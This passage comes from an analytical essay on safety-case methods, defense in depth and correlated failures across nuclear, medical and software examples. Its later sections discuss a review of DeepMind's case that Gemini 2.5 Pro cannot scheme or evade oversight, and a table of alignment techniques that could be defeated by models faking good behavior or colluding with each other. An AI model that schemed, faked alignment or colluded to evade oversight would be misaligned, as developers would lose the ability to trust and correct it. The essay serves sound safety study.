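| Similar pumps have had other keypad problems | A search of incident reports | Eliminated |
| Nurses often make some other kind of mistake | 3,000 observed entries on real wards | Eliminated |
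| The keypad has a rarer flaw that none of this revealed | None | Remains |

A second team can confirm that the first was careful and also help estimate how many flaws both have missed. Suppose each team independently finds ten possible flaws and eight of them are the same, so that together they have found 12. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same calculation gives 10 × 10 / 8, or about 12.5 flaws in all. If the teams had only five in common, they would have found 15 and the estimate would be 20, which suggests that about five have not been found. The estimate is too low if some flaws are hard for both teams to see, which is likely if their members have the same training.

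The trial on the wards also can't rule out rare mistakes. By the rule of three, 3,000 entries without a new kind of mistake show that such mistakes happen less than about once in 1,000 entries, so a hospital that makes 200,000 entries a year could still have up to about 200 of them. The evidence also depends on whether the nurses and wards were typical. The same doubts remain in the example by Goodenough and colleagues, where the designers have logs with no user mistakes but haven't shown that the users or the conditions were typical. They have therefore eliminated only four of the six doubts about the markings.

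At this point the engineers could add a generic defense, such as a limit that makes the pump refuse any dose above the safe maximum for the drug. The keypad may still have an unidentified flaw, so the doubt remains, but the limit supports a different claim, that a wrong entry won't lead to a dangerous dose, whatever caused the error. Engineers who add a generic defense therefore need to change the claim in their argument. If they mark the doubt as eliminated instead, they hide that a flaw may exist.

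The defense also brings new defeaters. The limit may be wrong for children, or the software that misreads the keypad may also run the check. The limit would probably stop a double push that turns 5 into 55, but if a nurse presses 8 instead of 5, the wrong dose may still be below the maximum. If the limit stops nine in ten wrong entries, up to 20 of the possible 200 a year would get through. Those 20 are a rough upper bound on the residual doubt, which is the doubt the engineers have failed to eliminate, and somebody has to decide whether the hospital can accept it.

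### How Assurance 2.0 treats doubts

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, engineers argue directly that the system is safe and use defeaters to challenge the argument. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the case, even a doubt as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone investigates the doubt, the software used to draw the case marks that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe.

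If the investigation shows that a doubt is mistaken, the engineers keep it with the answer, so that later reviewers with the same worry can see how the engineers resolved it. If the doubt is justified, the engineers must change the argument and perhaps the system, for example by adding a monitor that detects the dangerous condition during operation and keeps it from doing harm, unless they can show that the doubt is unimportant. In that case, they can accept it as a residual doubt.

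Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electrician who has installed a light and argues that it works. The argument covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and includes a side claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer doubts the side claim, because all three parts could work today and fail next week. The electrician listed every part but forgot to consider time, and so has to rewrite the argument to cover the future as well.

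In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set stricter rules for accepting residual doubts than just counting them. Engineers have to consider how likely it is that they have misjudged a doubt and what the worst consequence would be. If the risk is above a set threshold, the doubt is significant, and the engineers have to remove it or reduce the risk. Doubts below the threshold are minor, but their risks can add up, so the engineers have to keep track of them. For example, a tool that checks software may leave some questions for people to settle by hand, and Bloomfield and Rushby write that "10 might be OK, but not 100". The final case may contain only minor doubts whose combined risk is below the threshold, and doubts so trivial that even a large number wouldn't matter.

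This rule is hard to apply to an unidentified hazard because nobody knows its worst consequence. Taken strictly, the rule would make the doubt significant for any system that could kill people, however careful the hazard analysis had been. A generic defense can help by limiting the harm. If nurses load a pump with no more of a drug than a patient could safely receive all at once, no fault in the pump can deliver a fatal dose from that load. The engineers can then state the worst consequence of an unidentified fault without knowing what the fault is. However, nurses would have to refill the pump more often, which might interrupt the treatment. The limit also protects only against overdoses, and a pump that stops can be just as dangerous.

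### Why its authors prefer a positive argument

In a purely eliminative case, engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this approach, and accept that considering the opposite claim helps people avoid noticing only evidence that favors their own view. But they prefer a positive argument with the doubts attached.

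One reason is that they see defeaters as temporary. The engineers should have answered or explicitly accepted every doubt by the time they submit the case, and the reviewers need to see why the system is safe. They quote a colleague, Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". They also acknowledge that reviewers may want to know which objections the engineers considered, so their software can show or hide the answered doubts.

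They defend this preference only briefly, but their discussion of logic contains a stronger reason for it. A light is faulty if its bulb, switch or wiring is faulty. Showing that all three are sound proves that the light works only if nothing else can be wrong with it. A purely eliminative argument therefore needs a completeness claim just as much as a positive one does, and Assurance 2.0 already requires one as a side claim.

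### Doubts that nobody has thought of

The main objection to eliminative argumentation is that it counts only the doubts somebody has thought of. Goodenough and colleagues concede that engineers will never identify every doubt, just as they will never identify every hazard. They use "total confidence" to mean only that the engineers have eliminated all the doubts they identified.

A poor search for doubts can therefore score better than a careful one. Suppose one team thinks of three doubts and removes them all, while a more careful team thinks of 12 and removes 10. The careless team has 3|3, or total confidence, and the careful one has 10|12. Goodenough and colleagues advise readers to look at the number of remaining doubts instead of the fraction, but the careless team looks better by that measure too, because it has no doubts left and the careful team has two.

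Graydon's NASA paper *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) makes a different criticism. L. Jonathan Cohen, the philosopher who formalized Bacon's idea, used Baconian probabilities to rank hypotheses, not to count doubts. Cohen's example was a study of whether bees can tell colors apart. The researcher trained bees to find sugar on a blue card, then varied the shape, the smell and other conditions in case the bees were relying on those. In Cohen's system, scientists order such tests by how likely they are to expose a false hypothesis, and each test repeats all the earlier variations. A hypothesis that has passed the fourth test therefore has better support than one that has passed only the third in the same series. The numbers can't be added or compared between series.

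Goodenough and colleagues drop the ordering and count every doubt equally. Graydon uses two doubts about a set of software tests to show the problem. One is that the engineers tested the wrong version, and the other is that a random memory error corrupted the test report while someone was typing it. Removing either doubt gives 1|2, although testing the wrong version is a serious worry and the memory error is almost absurd.

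Goodenough and colleagues had already replied that sensible developers wouldn't pad a case with trivial doubts. Graydon answers that honest analysts can still divide the same uncertainty differently. Goodenough and colleagues had given an example of this. An analyst who counts the possible routes through the four-block program, instead of its blocks, finds only two, so the same successful test gives 1|2 instead of 3|4. They concluded that people shouldn't compare Baconian probabilities directly. Graydon goes further and recommends renaming the count and telling users that nobody has shown it to be useful.

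Replacing the count with an ordinary probability doesn't solve the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby's own early methods had a similar fault. One added up the doubt in each supporting claim, so five claims with 1 percent doubt each gave a total of 5 percent. Deleting one claim and all its evidence reduced the total to 4 percent. They argued that reviewers should notice the gap this would leave in the argument. In August 2025, they stopped recommending these methods for general use and turned to new ones that account for how the claims support each other.

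The criticism applies strongly to the numbers but much less to the written list of doubts. With the list, engineers have to ask whether they have found every doubt instead of whether they have found every hazard, but this makes the completeness problem easier to work on. Goodenough and colleagues hold that every step from several claims to a conclusion has at least one undercutting defeater, so engineers who follow the method can't leave out the doubt about completeness without breaking its rules. Engineers can also divide that doubt into narrower questions, as with the keypad, and an outsider can see which questions they never asked. Any experienced reviewer would see that the careless team's three doubts were too few, whatever the score.

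Eliminative argumentation has no set point at which to stop looking for doubts. Goodenough and colleagues stop when the people involved find no further doubts credible. Bloomfield and Rushby stop when no credible new information would change the verdict. In both cases, the people judging what is credible may be the same ones who overlooked the hazard. A doubt such as "we may have missed something" applies to every system, so recording it is useful only if the engineers add how they searched, what limits the harm if they are wrong, and who has accepted the risk.

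### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

There is some evidence that the method is practical. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of its successful use on real systems, including one by the engineers Diemert and Joyce about their own experience and another about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. These reports show that engineers can build large cases this way, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

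An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case shows what happens when a developer records its doubts but doesn't say why they are acceptable. In the safety case, published in 2025, DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would have to be able to evade oversight as well as the most skilled people can, and to understand its own situation at a basic level. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked both abilities.

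Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case and wrote down their doubts separately, to avoid influencing each other, and then worked through the argument step by step. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review isn't an independent test of the method.

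DeepMind had listed defeaters and called them important, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks. They found no estimate of how large those risks were and no explanation of why they were acceptable. The reviewers could see this gap because DeepMind had listed its defeaters openly, as eliminative argumentation requires, and a developer that listed none would have given them less to criticize.

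The reviewers also looked for doubts that DeepMind hadn't listed. DeepMind had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and had inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

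Knight Capital is a poor example by the reviewers' own standard. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage is a better example, since it may have cost the UK alone $2 billion or more. One counterexample defeats a claim that something can't happen. It shows that DeepMind's reason for ruling out severe harm from Gemini 2.5 Pro was inadequate, but not that the model could cause such harm.

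The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a product release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond a clarification at the start and comments on a draft, so DeepMind may have had answers it hadn't published. They state that a developer can't accept the remaining risks while a case has unmitigated defeaters. This is stricter than Assurance 2.0, which allows engineers to leave a doubt unresolved if they show that the risk is small enough.

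Even the milder standard required DeepMind to explain, for each defeater, how much harm could follow and what would limit it. Its argument already relied on one generic defense, human oversight, which is meant to stop harm whatever the model is trying to do. But DeepMind didn't describe which teams would use the model or how anyone would check its work. The reviewers point out that AI systems can act faster than people, produce more than anyone could read, and make the same mistake in many places at once. They also note that people checking the work get tired and come to trust the AI. Until DeepMind describes the oversight, nobody can estimate how much of the acknowledged risk that oversight would remove.

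## Whether an argument from generic defenses can be shown wrong

A skeptic may suspect that most arguments from generic defenses are as hard to check as DeepMind's appeal to human oversight. On this view the arguments are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. The skeptic has three complaints: accidents and years without accidents both seem to support the argument, nobody can tell when there are enough defenses, and "generic defenses" can mean almost any precaution.

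### Accidents that count as support

An operator can credit the defenses when a plant runs for years without harm, and conclude that there should have been more of them when an accident gets through. Some responses to Fukushima fit this pattern. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a guide for regulators, concluded that defense in depth "remains valid" and that the accident had reinforced its importance. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), who work for the French power company EDF, went further in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, writing that the accidents "confirmed the merits" of the concept. It is hard to imagine an accident that would have led them to conclude the opposite.

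An escape clause makes an argument from generic defenses harder to refute. According to one of the international statements that Drouin and colleagues collected, defense in depth ensures, "when properly implemented", that no single failure could lead to harm. If a single failure does lead to harm, defenders can reply that the plant hadn't implemented the concept properly. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot illustrate this problem using the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every Scotsman who goes without sugar supports the claim, but one who takes sugar can't refute it, because the speaker can deny that he is a true Scotsman.

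Defense in depth is a general recommendation, and one accident shouldn't be enough to refute it. After Fukushima, the IAEA concluded that the concept was sound but that plants needed more independence, redundancy and diversity at every level. The accident did refute a narrower claim, that this plant's defenses could cope with the natural hazards of its site. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the plant had no reliable defenses against flooding.

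Revising a claim after a failure is often legitimate. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that claims about computer security should develop through counterexamples, as the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do. But it should also be possible to show that the revised claim is wrong. An inspector could refute a claim that a plant can cool its core without alternating current, but a promise to strengthen the defenses at all levels isn't open to refutation.

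### Limits and definitions

The lack of an agreed limit on defense in depth can waste money. It can also make the argument impossible to show wrong, because nobody can show that a plant has too little defense if nobody can say how much is enough. Some rules do set a checkable minimum. According to another international statement in the collection by Drouin and colleagues, having several levels of defense never justifies running a plant while one is missing. An inspector can catch a plant that breaks this rule, but a plant that follows it may still have too few levels.

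The term "defense in depth" is just as loose. In a 1997 paper, Tom Kress, one of the NRC's advisers, included construction quality, inspections, maintenance, testing, backup power, physical barriers, siting and evacuation plans. Drouin and colleagues summarize this as meaning that just about everything the NRC does is part of defense in depth, and that it is difficult to pick out requirements that serve only that purpose. If the term covers every precaution, every plant has defense in depth, and its supporters can credit it with every year without an accident. Leveson similarly complained that supporters of Safety-II hadn't defined what it means for things to go right.

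Kress thought that the results of a probabilistic risk assessment could measure how well all the precautions worked together. That would make the argument testable, but only against the accidents the analysts listed, and the defenses are also supposed to help with accidents they didn't list. Nuclear Engineering International has published a proposal to specify the performance that people expect from the defenses instead of continuing to look for a precise definition.

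### Herley's asymmetry

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has made the most careful version of the charge, about computer security. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley 2016) starts from the fact that people can observe that a system is insecure, when someone breaks into it, but can never observe that it is secure, because someone may still break in later.

Let Y be the set of secure systems and X the set of systems that use a certain measure. Two claims about the measure are easy to confuse:

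- The measure is necessary: every member of Y is in X. Only a secure system without the measure would refute this.
- The measure is sufficient: every member of X is in Y. A break-in at a system with the measure would refute this.

To refute the claim that a defense is necessary for security, someone would have to show a secure system that lacks it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley, for example, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online store for fifteen years without trouble. This doesn't refute the advice that a secure password must be longer, since a thief may guess his next year.

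Security rules therefore tend to accumulate, since a new kind of attack is a reason to add a measure but no observation is a reason to drop one. Herley cites a calculation that someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi.

A safety case depends mainly on the claim that the system's defenses are sufficient to keep harm within tolerable bounds. An accident that exceeds those bounds counts against this claim, although by then people may have died. Herley's argument is a bigger problem for a regulator deciding whether to require another barrier, because that decision depends on whether the plant would be unsafe without that barrier.

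A regulator could instead make the weaker claim that a barrier improves safety, and compare systems that have it with systems that don't. Herley gives three reasons why finding no difference might not disprove this claim. The barrier may matter only in an accident that hasn't happened, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. Attackers may not have found the weakness it protects yet, or may have an easier way in. And if an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might need to follow millions of users for several years to see any effect.

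### Accidents without an opponent

Past performance is better evidence about accidents than about attacks, as long as the system and its surroundings stay much the same. Attackers can adapt to defenses, so a burglar who finds a good lock on the door may try the window, whereas protecting one pipe from corrosion doesn't drive the corrosion to another. Sabotage and the misuse of AI models are like attacks in this respect, because the people responsible search for ways around the safeguards.

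The other two difficulties apply fully to safety. Herley's partial remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a difference. For lifeboats, the condition is that the ship is sinking, so investigators would compare only the passengers of ships that sank. This is easy to do for seat belts, because cars crash often enough to compare people who wore a belt with people who didn't. Reactor cores have melted too rarely for such comparisons. To test a defense against rare accidents, engineers usually have to create the condition themselves, for example by cutting the power in a drill.

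### The same weakness in a hazard list

Proponents of generic defenses can reply that the hazard-first view has the same problem. A single new hazard refutes the claim that a list of hazards is complete, but no number of searches that find nothing new can prove it.

The claim that the list of hazards is complete can be refuted by the same logic as the claim that generic defenses would keep the harm within bounds, but more easily. If analysts discover an important hazard that nobody had listed, they have refuted the completeness claim, and they may have done so on paper before anyone was hurt. They have refuted the claim about generic defenses only if the hazard would also get past those defenses. However, the completeness claim is also more likely to be false, which makes it riskier to rely on.

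In practice, people can shield either claim from bad news. An analyst who claims only that the list includes everything important can dismiss a newly discovered hazard as unimportant. After accidents, nuclear experts have defended their risk calculations in similar ways. Downer (2013), in *Disowning Fukushima*, identifies four arguments they used:

- The calculations hadn't failed, because the tsunami was larger than the plant's design was meant to withstand.
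- Other plants have different designs, regulators or standards.
- The people responsible broke the rules.
- Analysts have since found and corrected the mistakes.

The argument about different plants has a long history. In 1983, the head of the IAEA's safety division wrote that an accident like Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. After the Chernobyl disaster three years later, many Western officials called it a Soviet accident, not a nuclear one. Downer accepts that all four arguments contain some truth and that regulators shouldn't abandon a method at the first contrary evidence. For example, an amateur who finds that water boils at 98 degrees Celsius probably has a faulty thermometer. But he objects that accident after accident has been treated as an exception.

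An argument from generic defenses is easier to show wrong when it gives a definite number. Before Fukushima, an often-cited estimate was one severe accident per reactor every 100,000 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a total of roughly 14,000 years, so if the estimate was right, the chance of even one severe accident was only about 13 percent. There had been severe accidents at three plants. Excluding Chernobyl because of its unusual design still leaves two, and the chance of two or more was less than 1 percent. The estimate may still be right for some newer reactors, but it was almost certainly wrong for reactors in general.

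### Turning vague claims into testable ones

Herley and van Oorschot observe that having to say what evidence would refute a claim forces people to make the claim precise. The table makes five vague claims about generic defenses precise in this way. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Vague claim | Testable claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| We monitor the service closely | In 20 unannounced faults, an alarm goes off within 10 minutes at least 18 times | Three late or missing alarms |
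| A failure won't spread | In 60 staged failures, no more than two affect a second data center | Three that spread |
| We can roll back quickly | In 12 monthly drills, staff restore the earlier version within 30 minutes every time | One slower drill |
| The plant can cope without power | A night crew called without warning has a portable pump delivering water within four hours | No water after four hours |
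| People check the AI model's work | Reviewers find at least 45 of 50 harmful sessions hidden among 5,000, and wrongly flag no more than 50 harmless ones | Six missed sessions, or 51 false alarms |

Each claim includes the condition under which the defense should make a difference, so a year without incidents can't confirm it. Before the test, someone also has to set the numbers and decide what will follow from a failure, such as delaying a release. Otherwise people can use the four arguments that Downer describes to dismiss a failure. For example, a company may be tempted to ignore the result of a failed rollback drill by blaming an engineer who forgot a password. The drill should still count as a failure, because engineers forget passwords in real emergencies too.

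The choice of numbers is a compromise, as the second row shows. If the limit were no spreading failures in 60, a defense that contains 98 percent of failures would fail the test about 70 percent of the time. With a limit of two, it would pass about 88 percent of the time. But a defense that contains only 90 percent would then pass about 5 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent under the stricter limit. Regulators who would rather reject a good defense than accept a bad one should choose the stricter limit or require more trials.

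A numerical safety target can't be tested if nobody can make the necessary observations. One such target is that a reactor's containment should fail in fewer than one in 100 severe accidents. By the rule of three, showing from experience that containment meets this target would take about 300 severe accidents without a failure. Engineers can instead measure how much air the building leaks at its design pressure. The result can refute a claim about leakage, but it bears on the target only if the pressure in a real accident stays within the design limit.

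### What the testable claims leave out

Herley warns that people can always make security testable by redefining it. For example, they can call a password secure if it withstands a certain number of guesses, but that test doesn't show whether a thief will ever try guessing. A company could similarly define safety as passing its drills. Its safety claim would then be testable, but might not help anyone predict future harm.

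To estimate the harm from unlisted hazards, an engineer would need to know how often they arise, what share of them gets past the defenses, and how much damage those do. The tests in the table provide evidence mainly about the share that gets past, so they don't show whether the defenses are enough for a system with frequent failures. The share also counts every failure equally, so a defense that misses five fatal faults out of 100 gets the same score as one that misses five minor ones.

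Testers also choose which failures to stage, so good results may not carry over to failures that nobody anticipated. And testing defenses separately doesn't show whether one event could defeat several of them at once. For example, the tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the plant's backup generators, which could have passed a test the day before.

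## Whether several defenses fail together

Tests like these give a failure rate for each defense, and engineers often multiply the rates to estimate how often all the defenses will fail together. The IAEA's advisers did this when they argued that three levels of protection, each failing once in a hundred demands, would all fail together once in a million. That figure is right only if the levels fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

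Even a rare shared failure can make the multiplied estimate far too low. Suppose that once in every thousand demands, an event such as a fire disables all three levels. Each level still fails about once in a hundred demands, so testing the levels separately would give much the same results as before. But all three now fail together at least once in a thousand demands, a thousand times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. When several defenses fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

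### Why hard cases defeat the multiplication

Defenses can also fail together because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the consequences for critical software such as flight controls. To protect against bugs, a developer can ask several teams to write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. The developer hopes that the teams will make different mistakes.

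Eckhardt and Lee imagine all the teams who might have written the program. The difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), is the share of those teams whose version would fail on it. The idea applies to other defenses too. Two separately built defenses both miss a particular case with probability θ(x)², so they are independent as long as the case is fixed. But nobody knows which case will come next, and averaging over all of them gives

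P(both miss) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E[θ] is the average difficulty, which is also the overall miss rate of a typical defense, and Var(θ) is the variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. Multiplying the two miss rates gives only E[θ]². Since the variance is never negative, this product underestimates how often both defenses miss, unless every case is equally hard.

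Suppose two separately built alarms each miss 10 percent of dangerous events. One event in ten is hard, and each alarm misses such an event with probability 0.82. Each misses any other event with probability 0.02. The chance that both miss an event is

0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² ≈ 0.068

The chance that both alarms miss an event is 6.8 percent, not the 1 percent predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. If one alarm has missed an event, there is an 82 percent chance that the event was a hard one, so the other alarm will probably miss it too. The second alarm catches only about a third of the events the first misses, although it catches 90 percent of events overall.

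Testing the alarms separately can't show whether they tend to miss the same events, because each would miss 10 percent whether or not some events were harder to detect than others. Engineers have to run both alarms on the same events and count how many both miss.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much the effect could matter in practice. They had no data on how difficulty varies, so they assumed that about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures and that at most a tenth of teams fail on any other input. An average version then fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under their assumption, five versions reduce failures only about a hundredfold, and it takes 17 versions to get fewer than one failure in a billion inputs.

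### An experiment with 27 programs

A year later, Nancy Leveson, who went on to develop STPA, and the computer scientist John Knight published a test of the independence assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students agreed not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

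Knight and Leveson then ran a million random tests on every program and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have coincided only about 126 times. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

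The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One program from the University of California at Irvine failed 97 times in the million tests, and one from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times. If their failures were independent, they should have failed together less than once. They failed together 94 times, so the Virginia program would have caught only 3 of the Irvine program's 97 failures. A different pair failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected if their failures were independent. Developers therefore need to measure the defenses they intend to combine, because an average for similar defenses could be badly wrong.

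Most of the shared mistakes came from subtle points that several people misunderstood in the same way. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification did not cause either mistake.

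The programmers were students and the programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other problems. The result also does not show that a second version is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

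### One flood and a dozen generators

Physical defenses share locations, supplies and maintenance staff. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engine airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off their oil plugs. Three engines protect an aircraft if one wears out, but not if mechanics make the same mistake on each.

The Fukushima Daiichi plant had more than a dozen backup generators when the tsunami struck in 2011. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing when needed, independently of the others, the chance of losing 12 together would have been one in 10²⁴, but this figure ignores the possibility of a flood. Most of the generators were in basements and flooded. Some that were cooled by air instead of seawater stayed dry, but were useless because the electrical panels that distributed their power were under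 water. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived along with its panels, and the staff used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool. The air-cooled generators differed from the rest, but most of them still depended on equipment in the same flooded rooms.

Nuclear engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its backup. If each component fails with probability p, then

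P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.1, both fail about once in 900 demands, compared with once in 10,000 if their failures were independent. Nearly all of these joint failures come from shared causes, so improving the components' separate reliability would help much less than removing what they share. Analysts estimate β from past failures, so it can account for bad parts and careless maintenance, which are common enough to appear in the records, but not for a kind of flood that has not happened before.

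Karl Fleming, who devised the method in the 1970s, and Fred Silady concluded in 2002 that the barriers in a reactor aren't independent either. The barriers enclose one another, so whatever destroys the inner ones strains the outer ones. Melting fuel ruins its cladding, then damages the steel vessel, and produces steam and hydrogen that raise the pressure in the containment. Official descriptions of defense in depth, such as that by Drouin and colleagues, nevertheless often call the layers "independent".

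Engineers can still multiply, provided that each probability assumes the earlier barriers have already failed:

P(A, B and C all fail) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The probability that every defense fails is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have. The NRC commissioners' target for containments is a conditional probability of this kind, since it limits how often the building may fail in a severe accident. The formula doesn't assume that the defenses fail independently, but the later probabilities are hard to measure.

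### Making defenses differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, examined what happens when developers deliberately use different methods, so that cases that are hard for one may be easy for another. If θ_A and θ_B are the difficulties of a case under methods A and B, then

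P(both miss) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if different cases tend to be hard for each. Two defenses could therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the alarm example, suppose one event in ten is still hard for each alarm, but no event is hard for both. Together they then miss about 0.4 percent of events. If they share half of their hard events, they miss about 3.6 percent together. They miss less than the 1 percent that independence predicts only if they share fewer than a tenth of their hard events.

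Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. But they think it reasonable to expect some benefit from using different methods, because no two methods have difficulty with exactly the same cases. The benefit can disappear if the more unusual method is much less reliable. A poor alarm, for example, may miss many of the events that a good one also misses. In that case, developers might do better to use the best method twice.

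Keeping the teams apart also restricts communication between software and system engineers, which is why Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, though Airbus used it on the A320. That communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements, which Dulac and colleagues consider the source of most software-related accidents. If the requirements are wrong, separate teams can all follow them correctly and produce programs that do the same dangerous thing.

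### Whether unlisted hazards are hard for every layer

A hazard that analysts leave off their list is also likely to be missing from the requirements for the defenses, because the people who compile the list usually help to decide what each defense must withstand. One oversight can therefore weaken all the defenses. At Fukushima, planners underestimated the largest likely tsunami, so the locations of the seawater pumps, generators and electrical panels all seemed safe.

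This can make the layers look much better in tests than they are. Suppose a listed danger arises once a year and two layers each miss it one time in a hundred, independently. Both miss a listed danger about once in 10,000 years. Suppose also that an unlisted danger arises only once a century, but each layer misses it half the time. Even if those misses are independent, an unlisted danger gets past both layers once in 400 years, 25 times as often as a listed one.

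A third layer of the same kind would cut the harm from listed dangers a hundredfold but only halve the harm from unlisted ones. A cruder layer that misses one danger in ten, listed or not, would cut both tenfold. In this example, the cruder layer is a much better choice, although it would do worse in any test that used only listed dangers.

Defenses that respond to a system's state are likely to handle an unlisted danger easily if it leads to a listed state, as when an unforeseen crack causes a familiar loss of cooling water. The layers of defense are more likely to fail together if the danger produces a state that nobody planned for or violates an assumption they all depend on.

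Engineers can look for shared assumptions without knowing what might violate them. For each layer, they can list what it needs, such as electricity, a working sensor, a dry room, enough time or a person who is awake. Losing any item that appears under every layer is a possible common cause of failure. For example, the portable pumps in the American FLEX program don't need the plant's own electricity, but they may need the same dry ground as the other layers.

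### Shared weaknesses in AI safeguards

AI developers also rely on several safeguards at once, which some call defense in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much correlation between failures matters with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail once in ten billion times. If they were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail one time in ten, and the last nine techniques would add no protection.

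Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI models behave as their developers intend. Three of them train a model on feedback. One uses feedback from people, another from a different AI model, and the third from a supervisor less capable than the model being trained. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, who rewards the winner. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns of activity inside a model that go with traits such as dishonesty. The table shows which conditions Dung and Mai think could defeat each of these five techniques.

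| Condition | Training on feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps | All three methods vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Models learn early to fake good behavior | All three vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Models collude with each other | Two of three vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | All three vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
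| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | All three vulnerable | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All three vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

The methods that take the fewest resources to use with today's models share almost all their weaknesses. A developer who uses all three kinds of feedback training therefore gets much less protection than three independent defenses would give. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, but both are vulnerable to the last condition, the one most like an unlisted hazard. Dung and Mai also doubt that developers yet know how to fit debate into the training of the most capable models.

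The other two techniques share fewer weaknesses with the rest. Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI models to solve, and the developers train stronger models on the results. Dung and Mai expect either technique to greatly reduce performance, so competing companies would be reluctant to adopt them.

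The table records two researchers' judgments, which they call exploratory, rather than measurements. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail on different occasions. Developers can measure how often safeguards already in use fail together. For example, they could send the same harmful requests to a model trained to refuse them and to a separate filter, and count the requests that get past both. The result would hold only for requests like the ones they tried, since attackers look for cases that every safeguard misses.

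### When another layer does harm

Adding a layer can also create a new way to fail. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed pieces of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966, one piece broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

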